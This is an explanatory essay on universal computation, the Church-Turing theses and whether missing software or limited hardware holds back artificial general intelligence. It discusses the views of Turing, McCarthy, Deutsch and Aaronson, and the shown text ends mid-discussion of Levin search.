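# Turing completeness and whether software or hardware holds back artificial general intelligence

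## What is a universal computer?

A universal computer is a machine that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Laptops, phones and data-centre processors are all universal computers, except that their memory is limited. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the first such machine in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), years before engineers built one.

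The idea also supports an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is software able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. If every universal computer can run every program, then machines that can run an AGI may already exist, and only the program is missing. Part of this argument follows from the theory of computation. The rest depends on how much speed and memory a human-level mind requires and how hard the program is to find. If capable hardware is plentiful and only the program is missing, a situation researchers call a hardware overhang, AI could advance abruptly once somebody finds the program.

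### Programs and Turing machines

A program is a table of instructions. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) explained it by comparison with the human clerks who did calculations and were called "computers". The clerk follows a book of rules exactly and has as much paper as the job needs. An electronic machine keeps both the rules and the working in its memory. One instruction might be to add the number in memory position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. Written as digits, this becomes 6809430217, where the final 17 stands for "add". Other instructions send the machine to a different line of the table, sometimes only if a certain position holds a zero. A short table can therefore produce a very long calculation, because the machine can repeat the same few lines until some condition holds.

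The Turing machine of 1936 is a simplified model of the same clerk. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one square at a time. It also has a finite number of internal states and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

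The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a very small one that prints 0101… for ever. It starts on a blank tape, and a blank square counts as 0. Only two of its rules ever come into use:

- In state 1, reading 0: write 0, move right, go to state 2.
- In state 2, reading 0: write 1, move right, go to state 1.

### One machine imitating another

This machine can only print 0101…. Turing showed that a single machine with a fixed table can do the work of every other Turing machine if its tape carries a description of the machine to imitate.

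The description needs a code. Turing wrote a state as D followed by one A for state 1, two for state 2, and so on. A symbol is D followed by some number of Cs, so that 0 is plain D and 1 is DC. R means "move right", and a semicolon goes in front of each rule. The 0101 machine then becomes:

;DADDRDAA;DAADDCRDA

The universal machine has this text on the left part of its tape. On the right it keeps a record of everything on the imitated machine's tape, with that machine's current state written just before the symbol under its head. At the start the record is DA D, meaning "state 1, reading 0". The universal machine compares those letters with the opening of each rule until it finds a match, which here is DADDRDAA. The rest of that rule, DRDAA, means "write D, move right, go into state DAA". The universal machine then writes a new record with those changes and repeats the process.

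| Steps imitated | Record (spaces added) | Meaning | Rule that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | DA D | blank tape; state 1, reading 0 | DADDRDAA |
| 1 | D DAA D | 0 printed; state 2, reading 0 | DAADDCRDA |
| 2 | D DC DA D | 01 printed; state 1, reading 0 | DADDRDAA |
| 3 | D DC D DAA D | 010 printed; state 2, reading 0 | DAADDCRDA |

The universal machine works by finding, comparing, copying and erasing letters, and Turing built each of these operations from Turing machine rules. To make it imitate a different machine, one changes the text on the left of the tape, not the universal machine itself. Turing's original design had a small error: it didn't add a blank square when the imitated head moved past the end of the record. The logician Emil Post added the missing instruction in 1947.

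Turing then replaced the letters with digits, using 1 for A, 2 for C, 3 for D, 5 for R and 7 for the semicolon. This turns the 0101 machine into the number 7313353117311332531. Every program can be written as a number in this way, and anyone who has the number can recover the program.

### How little it takes

A machine, language or model is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can imitate any Turing machine when given the right starting arrangement. Some Turing-complete systems look far too simple to be universal.

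Rule 110 is the best-known case. It operates on an endless row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, which all update at once. As Matthew Cook (2009) describes the rule in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if the cells on both sides are 1, and all other cells stay the same. A lone 1 turns into 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. Longer rows develop small patterns that move and collide, and Cook used the collisions to do logic. His method turns any Turing machine into a starting row, with one repeating pattern to the left, another to the right and the machine's tape encoded in the middle. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears in the row if and only if the Turing machine halts.

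Cook's proof that Rule 110 is Turing-complete uses cyclic tag systems, which are also Turing-complete and are simple enough to run by hand. A cyclic tag system has a string of 0s and 1s and a short list of other strings, which it cycles through in order, one per step. Each step deletes the first digit of the main string. If that digit was a 1, the step also adds the current list entry to the end; if it was a 0, it adds nothing. *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) gives an example with the list 101, 110, 10 and the starting string 11. The string becomes 1101, then 101110, then 0111010. The first digit is now 0, so the next step only deletes it, leaving 111010.

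To run a problem on a cellular automaton such as Rule 110, someone has to translate it into a row of cells and translate the result back. A sufficiently elaborate translation could do the whole computation itself. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, therefore require both translations to be simpler than the computation credited to the system. They proved that Rule 110 meets this requirement, with a translation time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

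Cook also designed Turing machines whose only task is to run Rule 110. One of them has just two states and five symbols, and it can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape holds suitable repeating patterns. All the translations involved make the program much larger, and simpler machines tend to need more complex input.

### The Church-Turing thesis and its physical version

Turing machines, cyclic tag systems and Rule 110 can all compute the same functions. In the 1930s Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proposed that these are all the functions one could reasonably call "computable". In logic, an effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, in a finite number of steps and without any insight. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can compute by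 an effective method.

The evidence for the Church-Turing thesis is strong. No one has found a counterexample, and definitions very different from Turing's, such as Church's, pick out exactly the same functions. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains, a proof would have to establish with mathematical certainty that Turing's account of a human calculator is correct, and nobody has done that.

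The Church-Turing thesis is about what a person can calculate by following rules with pencil and paper. The physical Church-Turing thesis is a separate, stronger claim that a universal computer can simulate every physical process, including storms, cells and brains, as finely as one likes. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each published a version in 1985. The claim has to be about approximation because, as Deutsch pointed out, a Turing machine works in discrete steps and cannot perfectly simulate a system whose quantities vary continuously.

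People often confuse the two theses. Turing and Church's arguments are about human calculation, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they don't support a thesis about physical systems in general. So the philosopher John Searle was wrong to write in 1992 that Church's thesis trivially implies that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain.

Whether the physical thesis is true is an open question. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a familiar equation can start from a computable state and then behave in a way that violates the thesis, though nobody knows whether such a starting state is physically possible. Randomness is a more ordinary difficulty, because if atoms decay at random, an endless record of their decays is almost certainly a sequence that no Turing machine could print. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's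 *Computation in Physical Systems* gives this little weight, since nobody can use a random process to solve a problem of their choosing. That seems right, and a simulated brain could in any case use a source of random numbers. The physical thesis is therefore plausible, but support for it has to come from physics rather than from the mathematics of universal machines.

### The promise and its two conditions

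Universality guarantees only that all universal computers can compute the same functions. A newer or faster machine cannot compute any others. Neither can a quantum computer, since a Turing machine can simulate one, although *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states that the simulation takes exponential time.

A universal computer cannot compute every function. Each program can be written as a number, so one could list all programs in order, but there are too many functions on whole numbers to list. Most functions therefore have no program. A famous example is the task of determining, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

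The guarantee also depends on having enough time and memory. A Turing machine's tape is endless, and a function counts as computable however long the machine takes to compute it. Turing deliberately defined computability this way so that no function would be excluded merely because the machine ran out of tape. Many functions that are computable in theory are therefore far from computable in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some may need more memory than one could build from all the atoms in the universe.

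Turing was aware of both conditions. The computer at Manchester in 1950 could store about 165,000 binary digits, roughly 20 kilobytes. Turing granted that real machines have finite stores but observed that one can imagine adding more as required. He said that a single digital computer could do every computing job, "considerations of speed apart". In a 1952 discussion of machine intelligence, the mathematician Max Newman objected that a routine might run for thousands of millions of years, and Turing replied that the time factor was where "all the real technical difficulty" would lie.

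### Software, hardware and compute

The division between software and hardware comes from universality. If an engineer built the 0101 machine out of metal, its behaviour would be fixed in its parts. On a universal machine, the same behaviour is a line of text that anyone can copy or change. An AI system's software is everything about it that people can copy as information: its code, training method and learned parameters. Its hardware is the physical machines, whose important properties are their speed, their memory and the rate at which data moves between processor and memory.

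Programmers build a modern AI system by writing a fairly short program and a training procedure, rather than writing out the system's behaviour line by line. The program combines its input with a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, and the training procedure adjusts those numbers over a vast number of examples until the output improves. The trained parameters are stored in a file. With 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, the file takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk, and a copy works just as well on another suitable machine. The parameters are software, even if a building full of processors worked for months to produce them, and in Turing's scheme they would sit on the left of the tape with the rest of the description. Hardware can therefore hold AI back either by being too weak to run the finished program or by being too scarce for anyone to find the program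 in the first place.

Engineers measure computational work in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine performs each second. Running compute is the number of operations needed to run a finished AI system, and training compute is the number used to learn its parameters.

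A system with 100 billion parameters typically does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each fragment of a word it processes, or roughly 2 × 10^11 floating-point operations (FLOP). A processor rated at 10^15 FLOP/s could in principle handle 5,000 fragments a second, although waiting for data from memory usually keeps it well below that. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per fragment. Training on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would occupy the same processor for about 190 years at its rated speed.

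Experimental compute is the compute researchers use for trial runs while looking for better methods. It has no comparable formula because it depends on how many ideas they try and how large a trial each idea needs.

An input is the bottleneck if having more of it would bring the result sooner and having more of the other inputs would not. If a laboratory has promising trial runs waiting for free processors, its bottleneck is hardware. Buying more processors would not help a laboratory whose processors are idle because nobody has an idea worth testing. The bottleneck can also differ by task within one laboratory, which may have far too few processors to train its next system but more than enough to run its last one.

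## How does the argument get from universality to a missing program?

Turing (1951) gave the core of the argument in *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC radio talk. A digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine if somebody programs it to work out what that machine would print. If brains are also a sort of machine, a digital computer with the right program will behave like a brain. The conclusion that only the program is missing also depends on existing computers being good enough to run it. Turing did not claim this about the computers of 1951, but some later writers have claimed it about the computers of their own day or earlier ones.

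In full, the argument runs:

1. The brain is a physical system, and human intelligence is something it does.
2. A universal computer can simulate any physical system as finely as one likes.
3. Existing computers are universal.
4. So some program would make an existing computer an AGI, given enough time and memory.
5. Existing computers have enough speed and memory to run such a program.
6. So only the program is missing.

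Step 4 follows from the first three. Step 5 is a claim about how much computing a mind requires, which doesn't follow from the earlier steps. If it is false, we lack the necessary hardware as well as the program.

The wording of step 3 makes the gap easy to overlook, because a real computer is universal only for jobs that fit in its memory. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, an episode of Joseph Walker's podcast, Deutsch told the psychologist Steven Pinker that the computer he was speaking on differed from a universal Turing machine only because it would eventually break down and its memory was finite. Those limits didn't affect the call, but either one might matter a great deal for a human-level mind.

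In 1950, Turing asked whether a particular computer could do well in the imitation game if it were given adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and an appropriate program. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Anyone who says that only the program is missing is assuming that computers already have enough storage and speed.

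### Can a universal computer simulate a brain?

Step 2 is the physical Church-Turing thesis, which needs support from physics. In his 1985 paper, Deutsch described a universal quantum computer, which can imitate any other computer working on quantum principles. He later went over the reasoning with Pinker. If physical objects obey quantum theory, none of them can carry out a computation that a universal quantum computer cannot. An ordinary Turing machine can compute all the same functions. An ordinary computer can therefore carry out any computation that a brain can, and one of its possible programs is an AGI.

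Deutsch has stated this result with varying confidence. In a 2012 essay, quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he wrote that universality remained a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), he said more exactly that he had proved that the thesis holds in physics if quantum theory is true. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *David Deutsch*, he also said that "we know that quantum theory is false" and that another theory will succeed it. This hardly matters for brains, because physicists expect quantum theory to fail in extreme conditions, such as those inside black holes, which are nothing like the conditions in brain tissue. So step 2 is a safe assumption about brains, though it isn't a theorem.

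Some philosophers and scientists deny that a computer could do everything a human mind can. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem rules out a mechanical mind. Gödel had proved that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas held that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so can do something no rule-following machine can. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

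Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He replied that nobody has shown that human minds are free of such limits, and that a person who catches out one machine has not caught out all machines at once. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, similarly observed in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that people can't guarantee to solve every problem in these areas of mathematics either. Lucas's mathematician also has to know that the rules are consistent, since otherwise the unprovable statement is false. Nobody could tell whether rules as complicated as those of a mind are consistent just by looking at them.

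Searle accepted that a computer could simulate a brain but denied that the simulation would understand anything. In his 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for handling Chinese characters and produces answers that a native speaker would accept, without understanding them. This may be a good argument about understanding, but it does not affect step 4, because an AGI only has to do the intellectual work and Searle assumes that the answers are good.

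Another objection is that nerve cells work with continuously varying quantities. Turing agreed that they do, and compared the brain with a differential analyser, a calculating machine that does the same. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly what the analyser would print if asked for π. But it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart. Likewise, an AGI has to think as well as a person, but it doesn't have to reproduce any particular person's next thought.

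If the brain were a quantum computer, an ordinary computer could still simulate it, but perhaps exponentially more slowly. The problem would then be in step 5, not step 2. In a shortened version of his 2012 essay (Oxford Martin School, 2012), Deutsch wrote that he and most researchers in quantum computation doubt that quantum effects explain the brain's special abilities.

### Which program would fit on existing machines?

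Some notation makes the gap between steps 4 and 5 easier to see. For any program P, let *r*(P) be the FLOP/s it needs to think at a human pace and *m*(P) the memory it needs. Let R and M be the speed and memory of an existing computer.

- Step 4: there is a program P that is an AGI.
- Step 5: there is a program P that is an AGI, with *r*(P) ≤ R and *m*(P) ≤ M.

If the cheapest AGI program needed a trillion times R, step 4 would still be true and step 5 would be false.

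Chess shows that a program can solve a problem in principle and still be too slow to use. Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) points out that the possible continuations of a chess position form a finite tree that is far too big to search exhaustively. A short program that searched the whole tree would play perfectly, and it would run on any universal computer with enough memory, but the sun would burn out before it made its first move. A much faster program for perfect chess may exist, but the slow one is no evidence that it does.

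Similarly, for minds, steps 1 to 3 establish that one kind of AGI program exists, a simulation of the physics of a brain. Simulating every atom would take an enormous amount of computation. Step 5 requires a program that does the same intellectual work with far less computation, either by simulating the brain coarsely or by working in some other way. Programs that need less computation almost certainly exist, since much of what the atoms in a brain do, such as keeping its cells alive, has little to do with thinking. Finding out how much less they can need requires studying brains and building programs.

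A human-level mind must also need some minimum amount of memory. A machine with *m* binary digits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* different states. Turing remarked that criticising a machine for lacking variety of behaviour is just saying that it lacks storage. A machine with ten binary digits has only 1,024 states, and no program could make it hold a conversation. The theory of computation does not determine how much memory a human-level mind needs.

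Pinker granted to Deutsch that some universal machine could in theory speak every language, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby, given arbitrary time and computing power. But he said engineers would never approach AGI that way and would have to narrow the problem down. Deutsch agreed, but thought Pinker had left out knowledge, the main thing such a machine would lack. Once "we have large enough computers", Deutsch said, the real problem is creating the knowledge to write the program. This assumes that the computers are large enough, which universality does not guarantee.

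### Turing's estimate

Turing tried to estimate how much storage a machine would need, rather than relying on universality to settle the question. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the lower ones and believed that only a very small fraction of that capacity was used for the higher kinds of thinking, with most of the rest probably holding visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 digits to play the imitation game, at least against a blind man.

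That is 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer and half of Turing's figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He thought a memory of 10^7 binary digits was already practicable. Larger memories would require more engineering work, which he expected to succeed.

He was more confident about speed. He wrote that the parts of a modern machine that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which left a "margin of safety". But a brain has tens of billions of nerve cells working at the same time, while the Manchester computer carried out one instruction at a time. If a program had to imitate all of those cells, a thousandfold advantage per part would be far too small. Turing's margin is real only if thinking uses a tiny part of the brain's activity, or if a program can reach the same results with far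 less computation.

Turing expected computers to have enough storage eventually, and their speed already seemed sufficient, so he concluded that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He produced about 1,000 digits of program a day and estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the necessary 10^9 digits, if none of their work was discarded. He wanted a quicker method and proposed a machine that would learn as a child does.

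Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with 10^9 digits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. By 2000 an ordinary personal computer had roughly that much memory, but no program could play the game that well. One could take this as evidence that software was holding AI back, as Turing had supposed, but the forecast would also have failed if 10^9 digits had been too little storage.

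### McCarthy's claim about the computers of the 1970s

McCarthy made a stronger claim than Turing. He thought the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them", though he noted that some people think AI requires much faster computers as well as new ideas. He revised his text in November 2007, so he meant the machines of the late 1970s.

McCarthy argued that computers had plenty of speed and memory, but that their abilities were limited to the intellectual mechanisms programmers understood well enough to write down. Computers could have some skills that people acquire as teenagers while still lacking some that two-year-olds have. Whenever a program needed a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, he took this as proof that its designers did not understand how to do the task efficiently.

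McCarthy's main example was games. By his account, beating a world chess champion with brute force and known methods took a machine, IBM's Deep Blue, that could examine 200 million positions a second. People playing Go, and to some extent chess, divide a position into parts, analyse them separately and then consider how they interact. Chess programs treated the position as a whole and compensated with more computation, which for Deep Blue meant many millions of times as much. McCarthy expected that programmers who understood the human method would write human-level chess programs that did far less computation.

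This is decent evidence that better software can replace hardware on a particular task, but poor evidence about how much hardware a whole mind needs. A grandmaster consciously considers few moves, but the brain may do an enormous amount of unnoticed processing to recognise at a glance which moves deserve attention. If so, the human method is less efficient than it feels. McCarthy gave no figure for the brain and no calculation for the machines of the 1970s, so his claim is best read as an expert's hunch, which can be tested numerically using estimates of the brain's processing.

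He also reported that most AI researchers believed human-level intelligence required new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would arrive.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that AGI is a software problem could mean any of these:

- **The program exists.** Some program would make a universal computer an AGI, given enough time and memory.
- **The program's absence is the reason we lack AGI.** If somebody handed us the program today, we could run it.
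- **More hardware would not bring AGI sooner.**

People move from one to the next of three claims, but each needs more support than the one before it. The first is that the program exists, which follows from universality and some physics. The second is that we lack AGI because we lack that program, which also requires step 5. The third is that more hardware would make no difference, which doesn't follow even with step 5, because people may need more hardware to find the program.

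On the day before training starts, the developers of the 100-billion-parameter AI system in the earlier example already own a computer that can store and run it. They lack only the software, a 200-gigabyte file of parameters. That file already exists in the mathematical sense, as one of the 2^1,600,000,000,000 possible files of that size, but a single processor would need about 190 years of training to produce it. With 10,000 processors, training would take about a week, so more hardware would give the developers the missing software sooner.

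Having a program also doesn't guarantee that a machine can run it. Even if someone had given Turing the same file in 1950, the Manchester computer could not have run it, because it had only about a ten-millionth of the storage the file needs.

More hardware would make no difference if the missing piece were an idea that trial runs could not help anyone find. Deutsch has argued that this is the case. Turing's estimate and McCarthy's hunch don't show that it is, because both are about running a finished program.

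### Deutsch's case that the missing piece is an idea

Deutsch first rules out hardware as the obstacle. He told Patel that brains are Turing-complete and that the only hardware limits on what they can think are speed and memory. Patel had asked why AIs could not be fundamentally more intelligent than people, but Deutsch's answer also applies to whether people could be fundamentally more intelligent than AIs. If love or mathematical insight depended on a special part of the brain, that part would communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. Someone born without it could still feel love or have the insight if an artificial device computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, so the special part would be only another computer.

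The example is a persuasive argument that no special kind of hardware is necessary, but it doesn't establish how powerful the device would have to be to send its signals in time. Deutsch doesn't deny that such limits matter. He mentioned to Patel that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. He thinks we can see clearly what universality is only if we separate limits of time and memory from limits on what a machine can compute.

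In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch adds that technology can equalise speed and memory between people and AGIs. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. Even if Deutsch is right that technology can eventually do this, it may not have done so yet, and step 5 is about the computers we have now.

The closest these discussions come to estimating the hardware a mind needs is Deutsch's guess that an ape's brain could run the program of a human mind. An ape's brain has far less memory, but he reasoned that people use only part of theirs at any moment. While talking to Patel, for example, he wasn't using his ability to play the piano or drive a car. If he is right, a human-level mind needs less hardware than a human brain has, but an ape's brain might still outperform a large computer.

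In the Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch wrote that AGI research had made no progress in six decades and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He argued that the whole problem belongs to philosophy, not to computer science or the study of the brain. In his view, people differ from everything else we know of because they create new explanations, which he, like the philosopher Karl Popper, thinks they do by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Nobody knows how to specify that ability in a program. Deutsch thought that a single idea might be enough to solve this, partly because so little DNA separates people from chimpanzees. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied that weak hardware was among the real reasons for the lack of progress.

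In 2019 Deutsch used the same point to criticize the usual way of building AI, in which programmers choose a testable objective and train a program to meet it. According to Deutsch, an AGI has no fixed criterion of success because it invents and revises its own objectives, so programmers who want to build an AGI will have to give up that technique. If he's right, using more processors for training will improve the programs but won't make them AGIs.

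However, in the same essay Deutsch asks whether we could make AGIs evolve from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world. He objects that success would make it the most immoral experiment in history, because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering, but he doesn't argue that it would fail. Such an experiment would need no theory of intelligence, only a great deal of computing, and faster computers would finish it sooner. Deutsch's own example therefore allows for hardware to be the bottleneck in finding the program.

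Deutsch has maintained this position in recent statements. He told Naval in February 2024 that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. In Sana's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he said that brains, chess engines and large language models are the same as hardware and differ only in their programs, and that an AGI is the one kind of program we do not understand "even in principle". He finds language models very useful and estimates that he writes about twice as fast with them, but he thinks their development is going in almost the opposite direction from AGI. In December 2025 he told The Spectator (*David Deutsch*, 2025) that AI developers were nowhere near AGI and that existing language models would not get them there.

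Sana's interviewer asked Deutsch what would count as a sign of progress. He answered that it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, rather than anything in a machine. Somebody could then use that explanation to write the program.

Deutsch has also accepted a different kind of evidence. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes an event on 24 September 2025 at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that a future language model might solve quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity. Altman asked about a GPT-8 that did this and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had found the answer. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing evidence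 of general intelligence.

That answer is hard to reconcile with the demand that a theory come first. Developers train GPT models on very large amounts of hardware without first explaining what general intelligence is. If one of these models passed Altman's test, developers would have found the program without the philosophical breakthrough that Deutsch considers necessary, and the hardware would have helped them find it.

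## What does universality leave out?

Universality leaves open how long a computation takes, how much memory it needs and how anyone could find the program. Step 5 of the argument, that existing computers could run an AGI, therefore needs support from a different branch of theory and from numbers.

### The cost of imitation

A machine that imitates another is usually slower than the original. Turing's universal machine has to search its list of rules and write out a new record for every step it imitates. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), a set of lecture notes, describes a universal machine that takes c² steps for each step of the original and uses c more squares of tape, where c is the length of the original's description. A description of 19 letters, like that of the 0101 machine, would require 361 steps for each step imitated. This factor stays the same however long the original runs.

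Differences in memory layout can slow a computation more. Some Turing machines have several tapes, each with its own head. A one-tape machine can simulate them by storing the contents of all the tapes on its own, but its head must then travel between the positions of the simulated heads. After T steps, those positions may be about T squares apart, so simulating all T steps can take about T² steps. For some tasks, no one-tape machine can avoid this slowdown.

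Hennie and Stearns proved in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (1966) that two tapes are enough to avoid most of the delay. Their machine can imitate T steps of a machine with any number of tapes in about T log T steps. It stores the imitated tapes side by side, with the symbols under all the imitated heads lined up in one "home" column. Instead of moving an imitated head, it slides that tape's symbols past the home column.

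Sliding a whole tape at every step would again take about T² steps. Hennie and Stearns therefore divided the storage on each side of the home column into areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more columns, and gave each area room for twice its normal load. Most moves disturb only the nearest areas. When those are full or empty, the machine uses its second tape to make a larger rearrangement, which leaves the areas near the home column partly full again. A rearrangement that reaches the *i*th area takes about 2^*i* steps but is needed only about once every 2^*i* moves. Rearrangements of each size therefore take roughly T steps in total, and there are about log T sizes.

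If the original job takes 10^15 steps on a machine that does a billion steps a second, it finishes in about 12 days. The two-tape imitation takes longer by a factor of the base-2 logarithm of 10^15, which is about 50, so it needs about a year and a half, ignoring constant factors. At T² steps, the job would take more than two thousand times the age of the universe.

Very simple universal machines once seemed to be far slower still. The early proofs that the smallest ones were universal encoded numbers as tallies, so a million took a million symbols, which made the imitation exponentially slow. The proof for Rule 110 used the same encoding. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, describe the better encoding they found. Many of the tiny machines can now imitate a job of *t* steps in about *t*⁴ log² *t* steps. This is far faster, but a job of a million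 steps would still take about 4 × 10^26 steps.

### The extended Church-Turing thesis

Results like these suggest a stronger claim, called the extended Church-Turing thesis. *The Efficient Church-Turing Thesis* (2006), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, quotes a version by the computer scientists Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani. They proposed that a Turing machine with access to random numbers can efficiently imitate any "reasonable" model of computation. "Efficiently" means that the imitation's running time is at most some polynomial of the original's, such as its square or fourth power.

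If the thesis is true and the brain counts as a reasonable computer, then an ordinary computer can imitate a brain without an exponential slowdown. That would come closer to establishing step 5 than the physical Church-Turing thesis does, because the physical thesis doesn't limit the slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can still be too large to be practical, as the fourth-power slowdown is for the tiny machines.

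*Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a workshop report, identifies quantum computers as the main challenge to the extended thesis. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method that would factor large numbers into primes in polynomial time. No known ordinary method can do so, though nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

Hangleiter (2026) argues in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* that experiments have already shown quantum computers doing something ordinary computers could not. The task is to run a random sequence of quantum operations and produce strings of 0s and 1s with the right probabilities. Google did this in 2019 with 53 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and other researchers later matched the result on ordinary computers. Researchers estimated that matching a 56-qubit experiment this way would take about 1.4 × 10^22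 FLOP. Experiments have since reached 98 qubits, and nobody has matched the larger experiments on ordinary computers.

The task has almost no practical use, and researchers have to check the largest runs indirectly because ordinary computers can't feasibly calculate the correct probabilities. Fewer than half of the scientists Hangleiter informally polled believed that anyone had shown a quantum advantage. Even so, the extended thesis looks false if quantum computers count as reasonable machines. It remains plausible for the processors that run AI, and also for brains if quantum effects don't explain their abilities, as most researchers in quantum computation think.

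### Why efficiency is more than an engineering detail

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that the running time of a computable function should interest more than just engineers. He argues that some gaps in running time are so large that they amount to differences in kind, like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

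Theorists usually call a program efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the problem's size, *n*, and inefficient if it is exponential. When *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2^*n* is about 10^30. Most changes of machine, including a change in the number of tapes, don't affect the distinction, because a polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Aaronson concedes that the distinction can mislead, since a program that takes *n*^10,000 steps is polynomial but too slow to be practical, while one that takes 1.00000001^*n* steps is exponential but fast for any ordinary problem. He defends it because it has matched practical experience so often.

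One of his examples comes from Gödel. No program can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel asked about the more modest task of determining whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A computer can do that by checking every string up to that length, but for *n* = 1,000 it would still be checking long after the stars had burned out. Gödel saw that a program that took only about *n* or *n*² steps would let machines replace mathematicians' reasoning on yes-or-no questions. The task is computable either way, but the practical consequences depend on how fast a program can do it.

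Another example is about what it means to know something. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1. Someone could try to beat the record by naming "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1". A simple program is guaranteed to find that number, yet nobody would say that we know it. Aaronson suggests this is because we have a fast method of writing out the digits of the record prime, but no method that we can prove to be fast for the next one.

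Naming "a simulation of every atom in a working brain" as an AGI program is much like naming the next prime.

### Programs that work only in principle

We can show that a suitable program exists even without relying on physics. Aaronson considers two people exchanging messages and assumes that one would decide whether the other was conscious within 10^20 bits, a generous limit. A finite table could list every possible conversation up to that length and, next to each, what a particular person would say next. A computer with enough memory could store this table and look up a humanlike reply to any message within that limit.

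Such a table could respond convincingly in any typed conversation, and building it would require no theory of the brain. But there are about 10^1,431 possible conversations of 1,000 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, and the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Aaronson concludes that if something fundamental prevents computers from passing Turing's test, it cannot be computability. Anyone who thinks that no computer could ever pass must claim that every successful program would be astronomically large or slow, or that people could never find one.

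Aaronson sees no compelling evidence that every successful program must be so inefficient, and little hope of proving it. Mathematicians have not even proved that P differs from NP, which roughly means that some problems are harder to solve than their solutions are to check. So theory has neither produced an efficient program for a mind nor shown that none can exist.

Critics of Searle's Chinese room have argued that its rule book is persuasive because readers picture something like a giant lookup table, which obviously understands nothing. A program small and fast enough to run would have to save space, presumably by representing concepts and reasoning with them. Aaronson finds this reply interesting but declines to endorse it. Whatever it implies about understanding, it helps explain why step 5 is difficult, since the program has to get the effect of the table without storing it.

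In 1973, Leonid Levin described another impractical program, Levin search, which solves any problem whose answers a computer can check, such as factoring a number. It runs all possible programs in turn, a little at a time, and checks their outputs. Each extra binary digit in a program's length halves its share of the running time. If some program of ℓ digits solves the problem in time T, Levin search solves it in roughly 2^ℓ × T.

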